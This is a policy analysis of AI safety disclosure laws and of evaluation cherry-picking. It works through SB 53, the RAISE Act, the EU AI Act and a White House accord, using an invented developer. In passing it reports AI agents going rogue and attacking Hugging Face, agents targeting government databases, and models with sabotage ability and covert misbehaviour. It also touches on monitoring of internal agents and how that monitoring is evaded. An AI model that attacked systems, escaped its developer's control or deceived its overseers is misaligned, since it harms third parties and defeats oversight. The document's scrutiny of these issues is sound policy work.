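California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law, which AGORA archives as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

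A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that sets out its capability thresholds and how it will test for them. It must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that includes this information meets this requirement. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

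These rules would have settled most of the 2025 disputes about late reports. Google treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as unreleased while it was a preview, but under SB 53 a developer deploys a model when it lets anyone outside the company use it. The law exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation, but Google would have had difficulty arguing that the exemption covered a preview open to the public. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no report because other models did better on benchmarks. Under SB 53, the requirement depends on computing power rather than benchmark rankings, so OpenAI would have had to show that it trained GPT-4.1 with less computing power than the threshold.

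Google might be able to keep part of its policy of publishing a full safety report "once per model family." The law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each developer decides which modifications are substantial and must explain in its framework how it does so.

Larkfield, the invented developer, has to summarise the result of its virus trial in the report if its framework lists student trials among its biology assessments. If the framework mentions only benchmarks and Larkfield ran the trial as a research project, the law doesn't clearly require Larkfield to include it.

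The ban on false statements limits what Larkfield can write instead. No developer covered by the law may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. If Larkfield wrote that its tests had found no meaningful help for novices, the hidden trial would make that statement misleading. If it wrote only that the model had scored below the threshold on three named benchmarks, the state would find it harder to prove a violation.

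This ban resembles the half-truth rule in securities law, but it protects different people. A developer can violate it even if nobody bought shares or lost money, and the statute excludes a fall in share value from its definition of property damage. A result that could never move the share price may therefore still be material. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects a developer that missed a danger despite honest testing.

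Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions. But the law requires only summaries, and leaving a result out of a summary isn't a redaction, so Larkfield wouldn't have to disclose the omission.

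The public gets no report on models that a developer only uses internally. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses and tells the office about. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office must restrict access to staff who need to know. This confidentiality is sensible because it removes most of the good reasons a developer might have for leaving something out of a summary. However, the statute doesn't expressly let the office demand the assessment behind a summary, or require the office to compare the two.

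Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model used it to get around its developer's controls, this happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it materially increased catastrophic risk. California says OpenAI lost control of its agents in 80 or more incidents, but many of these might not qualify. The office must publish anonymous totals every year from January 2027, but only for incidents that qualify.

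A company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden statement, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The statute doesn't specify whether each day of delay counts as a separate violation, as it does under American drug-trial law.

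The risk that staff will report a violation may deter developers more than the fine. A developer may not prevent employees who assess or manage critical safety risks from reporting a violation of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority, or punish them for doing so. It must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If Larkfield's biologists knew that the published summary was misleading, no confidentiality agreement could legally stop them from reporting it. An engineer on an unrelated product team who saw the same result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law for protection.

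### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. According to the card, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The model passed the company's thresholds on all three hacking evaluations. In one, it completed 12 of 15 attack scenarios on simulated networks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, but could not rule it out.

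The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had then failed to follow its own framework. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the framework calls for special safeguards at this level against misbehaviour by the model, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. Tyler Johnston, its founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it.

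OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only when a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). OpenAI cited indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts in saying that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous.

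OpenAI's system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But Irregular, a security company that tested the model, found that the model could not complete any of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research reported that the model had strong sabotage abilities when told to use them, and that its rates of covert misbehaviour were low but nonzero. Since OpenAI published all of these results, the complaint is about who decides what a framework means when the company that wrote it calls the text unclear.

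SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not the separate duty to comply with the framework. If a court read the framework as Calvin does, OpenAI's sincere belief in a different reading would not clearly excuse the company, though the attorney general could consider that belief when judging severity. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, vague drafting would become a useful defence, and companies would have less reason to write their commitments precisely.

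No court has had to choose between them. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, Nolan (2026) reports that Johnston said the models in the attack had clearly worked independently for a long time and asked where the safeguards were now. Nolan reported no official action on the February complaint.

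Several experts told Nolan that the models in the attack also appeared to have reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston himself noted that the definition of Critical was vague enough to dispute, since it refers to unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not directly say whether the models had reached Critical, but promised a technical report after a review. California now requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish, though OpenAI's was voluntary when first written and Nolan still describes it that way.

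California sued OpenAI in November, mainly under older laws. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI violated its own internal policies and that its public assurances about safe testing were misleading. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute, so the choice of law doesn't mean that the state thinks OpenAI obeyed SB 53.

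The older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it works, while SB 53 provides only a fine for a reporting failure. Xinhua reports that the state is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, restitution, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. It would take 400 of those $2,500 penalties to equal one maximum fine under SB 53.

Kumayama, Levi and colleagues point out in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* that general laws, including California's ban on false advertising, could apply to the frameworks developers publish. A company's safety promises could therefore be used against it even where SB 53 does not address them.

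### New York, and what the frameworks promise

Kumayama and colleagues also wrote that California's SB 53 could become a template for other states. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended version largely follows SB 53. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, which they may redact on grounds similar to those in SB 53. They may not make materially false or misleading statements.

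New York's version is stricter in two respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California allows 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The department's staff already examine banks, so they may learn to question summaries that lack detail sooner than an emergency-services agency would. The department cannot enforce these duties until they begin on 1 January 2027.

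Both states hold developers to frameworks that the developers write themselves, so a weak framework creates a weak legal duty. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and scores for the transparency of evaluation results ranged from 0 to 77 per cent.

These figures measure what the companies promised in writing, and a company may publish more or less than it promised. The scoring was also done just before SB 53 took effect. The law now requires a summary of results from every large developer, including one whose framework promised nothing. But a developer still decides which assessments its framework contains, and a company that promises little can comply more easily than one that promises a lot. SB 53 also lets a developer reduce its promises later if it publishes the new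 framework and a justification within 30 days.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation since 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The documentation must describe how the developer evaluated the model and what the results were, and the AI Office can ask to see it.

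The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the legal duties. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company that signed gives the AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the European market. The company may take up to 15 more working days if it is acting in good faith and submits an interim report on time. The model report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion.

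The company must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can request more. The samples can reveal problems that a summary score hides, such as a model refusing to answer or a test program crashing. But five samples from a test with hundreds of tasks will miss most rare failures. If a model does something alarming in 2 per cent of its attempts, a random sample of five has about a 10 per cent chance of including one of those attempts.

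The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Signatories publish a public summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Outside researchers may therefore learn nothing new, even if European officials have a detailed account.

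The Code also covers incidents that California's definition probably excludes. A signatory has five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The penalties are much larger than California's. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, the maximum would be about $10.5 billion on its 2024 revenue. The Commission can impose these fines for breaking the Act or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. If the Commission has formally requested all of Larkfield's biology results, Larkfield commits an offence by leaving out the virus trial, even if every sentence in its answer is accurate.

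But the Commission has to know what to ask for, and it has had the power to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The later deadline covers all four models whose reports were missing or late in 2025, since the last of them, Grok 4, came out that July. The model report is also due only when a developer markets a model in the EU, so a model kept for a company's own research may never have one.

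### Washington's voluntary arrangements

OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed in August 2024 to let a US government institute test their models before release. Federal officials cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026 under a pre-release testing arrangement, but Congress has not required such testing. A government that runs its own tests relies less on the results a developer chooses to share. However, it still sees only the models and versions the developer provides, and the developer does not have to publish the findings.

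A review that clears a model for release also misses much of what happens inside the company. According to Nolan, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July. California alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during experiments. Testing the version customers will use reveals little about the danger of running a model without those safeguards.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the Seoul commitments, did not sign. The two-page document calls for controls that monitor a model's capabilities and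 behaviour, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them.

Under the accord, an auditor of this kind assesses whether a developer's controls work and reports to the company's own board. The auditor could find that testing is careless or that staff ignored a warning. As Mascellino describes it, though, the accord doesn't require the company to publish its test results or the auditor's findings, or to give them to the government. A developer with excellent controls could therefore learn how dangerous its model is without telling anyone outside the company.

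The accord creates no new legal duty, though its text allows that legislation may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The same day, opponents in Congress blocked a bill that would have made reviews of AI models mandatory. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

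The September text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

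The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the public might wait years for a finding or never get one. The deadlines do make it possible to check whether a company has hired an auditor. If a company announced an audit that had not taken place, California could treat the announcement as a misleading statement, much as it has treated OpenAI's assurances about its test environments.

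### Could a developer comply and still omit a bad result?

The table gives the answer to this question for each instrument. The answers assume that the developer has the result, that it is accurate, and that no whistleblower or court order has revealed it.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Could a developer comply and still omit an unfavourable result? |
|---|---|---|---|
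| SB 53: public transparency report | In force | $1 million per violation | Yes, if the test is not part of its framework and the report is not misleading without it |
| SB 53: summaries of risk from internal use | In force; confidential | $1 million per violation | Yes, because a summary need not list every test, though it must not mislead |
| SB 53: incident reports | In force; confidential | $1 million per violation | Yes, if the incident falls outside the narrow definition |
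| RAISE Act | Begins 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Yes, on much the same terms as in California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | From the public, yes. From the AI Office, only if the result is not relevant to the risk assessment and officials have not asked for it |
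| Federal pre-release testing | Voluntary | None | Yes, although the government may find the same problem in its own tests |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | None | Yes, because the reports go to the company's board |

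## What would a reporting rule need in order to prevent cherry-picking?

Under most of today's rules, an AI developer can leave out a bad result and still comply, mainly because nobody outside the company has a list of the tests it ran. A rule against cherry-picking has to start by requiring developers to share that list. It also has to deal with weak tests, tests of the wrong model and late results, because developers can still avoid getting bad results even if they can't hide them.

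California legislators considered some of the missing provisions and dropped them. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written less than three weeks before the bill became law, lists the changes they made to satisfy opponents. They removed assessments of internal models from the public reports, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. These gaps need not be permanent, since *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy.

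PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill that would make developers report dangerous capabilities, and Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) describes a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure. A duty to report dangerous capabilities won't stop cherry-picking if the developer decides which results count as dangerous.

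### A list that exists before the results

A register of planned evaluations would work much like a clinical trial register. Before training a model, the developer would file an entry for each test, including the result that would count as a warning. If the developer later dropped a test because the result was bad, the entry would stay in the register with no result reported.

Filing that early makes it harder to rehearse a test in secret, but a developer can still register a poor test. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) warns that researchers can register a measure that is a poor proxy for success in real use, or a dataset that isn't representative. Larkfield, the invented developer, could register a multiple-choice biology quiz but not its virus trial.

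A register is of little use unless the developer must also report every registered result or explain why it is missing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) asks for such explanations because readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the testing. Its example is METR's assessment of GPT-5, which stated that the model's limited abilities as an agent made some sabotage tests unnecessary.

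Developers could abuse the explanations. If the first results of the virus trial look bad, Larkfield could stop the trial and report that it ran out of money. The rule would have to require developers to report partial results from abandoned tests. It would also have to cover unregistered tests that cross a warning level, or developers could keep awkward results out of the report by calling the tests research projects. Without help from an employee, outsiders would rarely discover that a developer had left out such a test.

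### The tests and the model

A developer can comply with a register by planning very little testing. To prevent this, an authority would choose a minimum set of tests for each hazard and specify how the model is elicited, including the number of attempts. A developer could then no longer skip an inconvenient test, run it with little effort, or alter it without saying so. McCaslin and colleagues found reports in which developers had substantially modified published benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes.

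American product-safety law requires manufacturers to run fixed sets of tests, which leave some risks unchecked. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives two examples. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but they don't have to test them for a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test whether the smoke is poisonous.

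An AI developer could train its model to look harmless on the required tests, or the model could be dangerous in ways those tests don't measure. A fixed elicitation method also becomes outdated, since tests run with the best agent software from January may understate what a model can do in June. Requiring two scores would help, one from the standard setup and one from the developer's own best effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

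The rule must also specify which model the developer tests. Delaney and colleagues would cover any internal system that is riskier than everything the developer has released. A system qualifies if it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out, for example because the model doesn't reason in human language. Under this rule, Larkfield could not test only the filtered product while its staff used a stronger, unfiltered version.

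Internal models change constantly, and some variants may last only days. Delaney and colleagues would let a developer report on the riskiest of several similar models and explain why the report's argument also applies to the others. The developer would choose that model and could choose badly or dishonestly. An authority could limit this by sometimes picking a saved snapshot at random and asking for the standard tests on it.

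### Deadlines and definitions

If developers don't have to report on a model until its release, they can leave their strongest models unreported for as long as they keep them internal. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a 2025 METR essay, argues that developers should at least test a model for dangerous abilities before using it widely inside the company.

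Proposals differ on how soon developers should report a change. Delaney and colleagues want a report within 14 days if a change undermines the developer's safety case, which is its structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They also want a report every quarter, in case many small changes add up to a large one. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for federal law from the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), bases its timetable on the SEC's. Developers would report every quarter on how far AI has automated their research, and would report any material change within four business days of discovering it.

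The fixed dates are necessary because the shorter deadline applies only after a developer notices and admits a change. A developer could still split one large upgrade into several small ones, or postpone the test that would show the upgrade mattered. A rule could limit both by requiring the minimum tests before wide internal use, a filing within 14 days of the start of that use, and a public summary each quarter.

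Developers can also change what their results mean by revising their frameworks. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish and justify these changes. A better log of changes would include the old and new wording side by side and list every recent result that moves into a different category. With such a log, readers could have seen whether any existing result was affected when OpenAI narrowed its High level for biology in 2025.

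Even with a log, a developer can openly lower its standards. ARI would prevent that by having a regulator set minimum standards that never permit a smaller safety margin than before. A log also wouldn't show a change in interpretation when the text stays the same. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned this kind of change.

### A signature and a fine

ARI wants each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework. To prevent cherry-picking, that officer should also sign a statement that the report contains every result the rule requires. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives and chief financial officers of listed companies to certify their regular reports.

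Requiring an officer to sign that the list of results is complete would make omissions easier to prosecute. Under SB 53, the state has to show that a summary is materially misleading, which lawyers can dispute for years. A signed statement of completeness would be false if even one result were missing. A developer could get around this by choosing an officer who knows very little about the results, so the rule should require the heads of the testing teams to sign for their own results first.

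Whether a developer obeys will depend partly on what it risks by disobeying. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure* (2022) describes a model in which companies must disclose bad news but can illegally withhold it, and the truth comes out only if they are caught. Suppose Larkfield saves $100 million by hiding the virus trial and has a one in five chance of getting caught. Only a fine above $500 million would deter it. California's maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of $200,000. The European maximum is 3 per cent of turnover, so a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion would face a fine of up to $300 million, with an expected cost of $60 million.

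If the chance of getting caught rises to one in two, any fine above $200 million is enough, including the European maximum. Better checking can therefore substitute for a larger fine. Large fines that nobody imposes, like those in American drug-trial law, deter very little.

*The enforcement of mandatory disclosure rules* (2018) concludes from an economic model that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages companies from looking for information. ARI's plan is meant to limit the second effect by punishing knowingly false statements and missing records, protecting developers that correct their own errors in good faith, and never penalising a developer just for a truthful disclosure.

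Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested encouraging early reporting with safe harbours, which protect companies from liability. ARI rejects any such immunity. Its position is better for dangerous models, because a developer that could escape liability just by reporting a hazard would have less reason to fix it.

### Questions about internal models

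Charnock and colleagues wrote the most detailed proposal on what developers should disclose about the models they use internally. It covers any model that does "privileged" work, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if the public can also buy it. They argue that outsiders need to know how much freedom these models have inside the company.

| Category | What developers would disclose | Benefit | Risk |
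|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models, benchmark scores, share of internal computing used to run these models | Outsiders can spot jumps in ability and judge the pace of progress | Reveals research strategy, may push rivals to speed up, and testing is costly |
| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human steering, how much of their work humans review | Shows where an accident or sabotage could do most damage | Reveals valuable workflows and may attract criticism |
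| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, results of misalignment tests | Outsiders can judge the safeguards and help repair them | May help attackers or a misaligned model, and may expose weak safeguards |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, planned responses to worrying behaviour | Shows whether anyone is in a position to stop a dangerous use | Embarrassment, less self-scrutiny, and an excuse for rivals with equally weak rules |

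They think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. As an example of the benefit, they cite David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Charnock and colleagues would also prioritise four disclosures because they offer a large benefit for a small burden. Developers would report which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they plan to respond, how their internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, and what safeguards they use. They would also report what share of the changes to their training process a human expert reviews, and how. Charnock and colleagues prefer regular reports to extra pages in a system card, because a system card can miss internal work that isn't tied to a release.

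This would give outsiders information that test scores don't contain. For example, a model with a middling score on research tasks is more worrying if it edits the next model's training code and nobody checks the edits. But the proposal does little to prevent cherry-picking. The developer chooses which benchmark scores to report ("a few public benchmarks you consider especially relevant"), and none of the four priorities requires a score.

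Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because regulators could later use the written record against them. That seems too optimistic when the fine is $1 million and a false impression could be worth far more.

### Who should read what

Developers can't publish everything, so the rule needs tiers of access. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop supported sharing general findings widely and reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the level of detail to depend on each reader's security clearance and legal role.

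A reporting rule would give the authority the full record of tests, scores and transcripts, and give the public the conclusions. A few details are too dangerous to include in either, such as the step that Larkfield's students got wrong or a working attack on an unpatched browser. The developer would keep these in a sealed archive and give the authority a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Cleared inspectors could read the originals at a secure site.

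Separate storage is a sensible precaution because government computers also get hacked. California alleges that OpenAI's agents targeted foreign government databases. Delaney and colleagues would put details of defences against dishonest employees in a confidential annex. They also advise developers editing the public version to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read it.

The confidential tier may not need a new computer system. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

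A reporting rule should make some assessment results public, though it is tempting for officials to keep them all confidential. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* notes that a federal executive order, EO 14409, set up a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities. In August 2026, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* quoted ARI's objection to the government's unpublished rules: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Keeping all results confidential creates a similar problem, because the public can't tell whether officials ignored a warning.

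To be useful, the public version would have to contain at least:

- the number of registered tests for each hazard, how many the developer finished, and why it abandoned the rest;
- for each test, whether the result crossed the warning level, which version of the model took it, and whether safeguards were on;
- the dates of the results and of the model's first wide use inside the company;
- the developer's conclusion, together with the strongest argument against it, which Delaney and colleagues also ask for;
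- any change to a threshold or definition since the last report;
- what kind of material the developer removed, and whether that material would change the conclusion.

The last item can be brief. The statement about redactions in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is one sentence long. Larkfield could list its virus trial as "biology trial 3, warning level crossed, no safeguards" without helping anyone grow a virus.

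### Forty evaluations at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield runs 40 hazard evaluations on three checkpoints, or saved versions, of a new model. Six of the results cross a warning level.

| Checkpoint | Description | Evaluations | Crossed a warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early in training | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | Strongest version, no safeguards; staff use it from 1 March | 18 | 5: the virus trial, three hacking tests, one test of automated research |
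| 3 | Safeguards added; released on 1 June | 12 | 1: a hacking test |

Under voluntary reporting, Larkfield publishes a system card on 1 June with 11 of the 12 results for checkpoint 3, leaving out the hacking test that crossed the warning level. Every number in the card is correct, but the model appears to have passed every test. If Larkfield had picked 11 of the 40 results at random, it would have had about a 12 per cent chance of picking none of the six warnings. Readers can't do this calculation because they don't know there were 40 tests.

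Now suppose Larkfield is under a summary duty like California's. Its framework covers all the tests except the virus trial, which Larkfield ran as a research project. The public report summarises the 12 tests on the released version and mentions one warning. Larkfield treats checkpoint 2 as an internal model, so the public learns nothing about it. In a confidential summary, Larkfield tells the state that some hacking and research tests "exceeded internal warning levels" and that it considers the risk acceptable. A prosecutor might call the public report misleading, but only after learning what it left out.

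Under the full rule, Larkfield's register has 42 entries, including two for tests it planned but abandoned. Larkfield explains that the software for one broke before the first run and that earlier models had already reached the top score on the other. By 15 March the authority has all the results for checkpoint 2, including those from the virus trial. The quarterly summary of 31 March discloses to the public five warnings about a model that Larkfield's staff are already using, and the sixth is disclosed on 1 June.

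| | Voluntary reporting | Summary duty | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings the public learns of | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Does the public know how many tests Larkfield ran? | No | No | Yes |
| When the public first hears of a warning | Never | 1 June | 31 March |
| What the authority knows about the virus trial | Nothing | Nothing | The full result, with dangerous details open to inspection |

The complete list can also protect Larkfield from unfair alarm. If each test had a 5 per cent chance of crossing its warning level by chance, 40 independent tests would produce two false warnings on average, so two warnings would be no reason for alarm. Six or more would occur by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Readers, including a journalist who has received only the six bad results, need the total number of tests to tell whether the warnings could easily be due to chance.

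### Objections

Opponents of mandatory reporting raise at least five objections. A well-written rule can answer the objection about small developers and most of the one about boilerplate. It can only partly answer the others, the most serious of which is that developers will test less.

Exempting small developers would keep their costs low. ARI's plan applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come from setting up the first report, though they didn't estimate it. As training methods improve, the exemption may eventually cover developers whose cheaper models match today's strongest. ARI would have the regulator review the computing threshold regularly, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting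 by January 2027, whether to change its definitions.

Long disclosure documents tend to fill up with boilerplate. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which a company looks safe because it discloses information or satisfies metrics that don't improve safety. It recommends aiming disclosure duties at safety outcomes instead of lists of metrics. A register is such a list, so the choice of tests matters a great deal. But a developer can't use boilerplate to answer whether a test crossed its warning level. ARI similarly bases its filings on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous AI work, and treats the company's own estimates as a supplement.

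Food labels are an encouraging precedent. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) summarises research showing that companies with healthy products volunteer nutrition labels while others often don't, and that mandatory labels change what people buy by revealing bad attributes. Developers will probably still write boilerplate when they explain why a risk is acceptable, and Delaney and colleagues allow a quarterly report to repeat most of the previous one if little has changed. Boilerplate and repetition are tolerable as long as the results are complete.

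Tiered disclosure addresses most concerns about rivals and attackers, but not all. Even a bare count of warnings on an unreleased model could prompt competitors to speed up, and attackers may try to steal the confidential archive. The authority may therefore have to delay some public summaries and will have to protect the files well.

One experiment suggests that a registered test plan can remain usable as new models come out, despite critics' further objection that registers would go stale within weeks because models change so fast. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried its method on 14 existing models, then registered the whole procedure on 25 March 2026, along with a rule for which future models would qualify. It later ran the procedure on six models released after that date, from Grok 4.20 to Claude Opus 4.8. A developer could register its tests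 in the same way, before it knows what its next model can do.

Test questions go out of date faster than the plan does. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a score as the model's true quality plus a systematic bias plus random noise divided by the benchmark's validity, so halving the validity quadruples the variance of the noise term. Validity falls as models master the easy questions, because a question can distinguish strong models only if it is about as hard as they can manage. Esposito and Zhang recommend publishing the procedures while keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly. New questions need scarce experts and cost more as models improve, so an authority that can't afford them would end up with a register full of tests that every model passes or every model fails. Planning in advance can also add stress for researchers and lengthen projects,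 according to evidence cited in *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues for making preregistration mandatory in AI research.

Polinsky and Shavell best state the argument that a duty to disclose will make developers test less. A company that is allowed to hide bad results can only gain from testing, apart from the cost of the test. Suppose a good result would add $30 million to Larkfield's profits, a bad one would subtract $30 million, and the two are equally likely. If Larkfield must disclose either result, its expected gain is zero, so it won't pay $10 million for the test.

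If disclosure is voluntary, Larkfield can hide a bad result. Customers' suspicion of its silence would then cost it $5 million, but it would lose that much without testing too. A good result would improve its position by $35 million, so the test is worth $17.5 million on average and Larkfield runs it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either system can be better for society, depending on whether the extra good news outweighs the hidden bad news.

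They also point to the remedy, which is to regulate which tests companies run. If a government could do this perfectly, disclosure duties would not harm testing. The minimum set of tests covers the hazards that regulators already understand, but the bicycle and mattress rules show that regulators don't understand every hazard.

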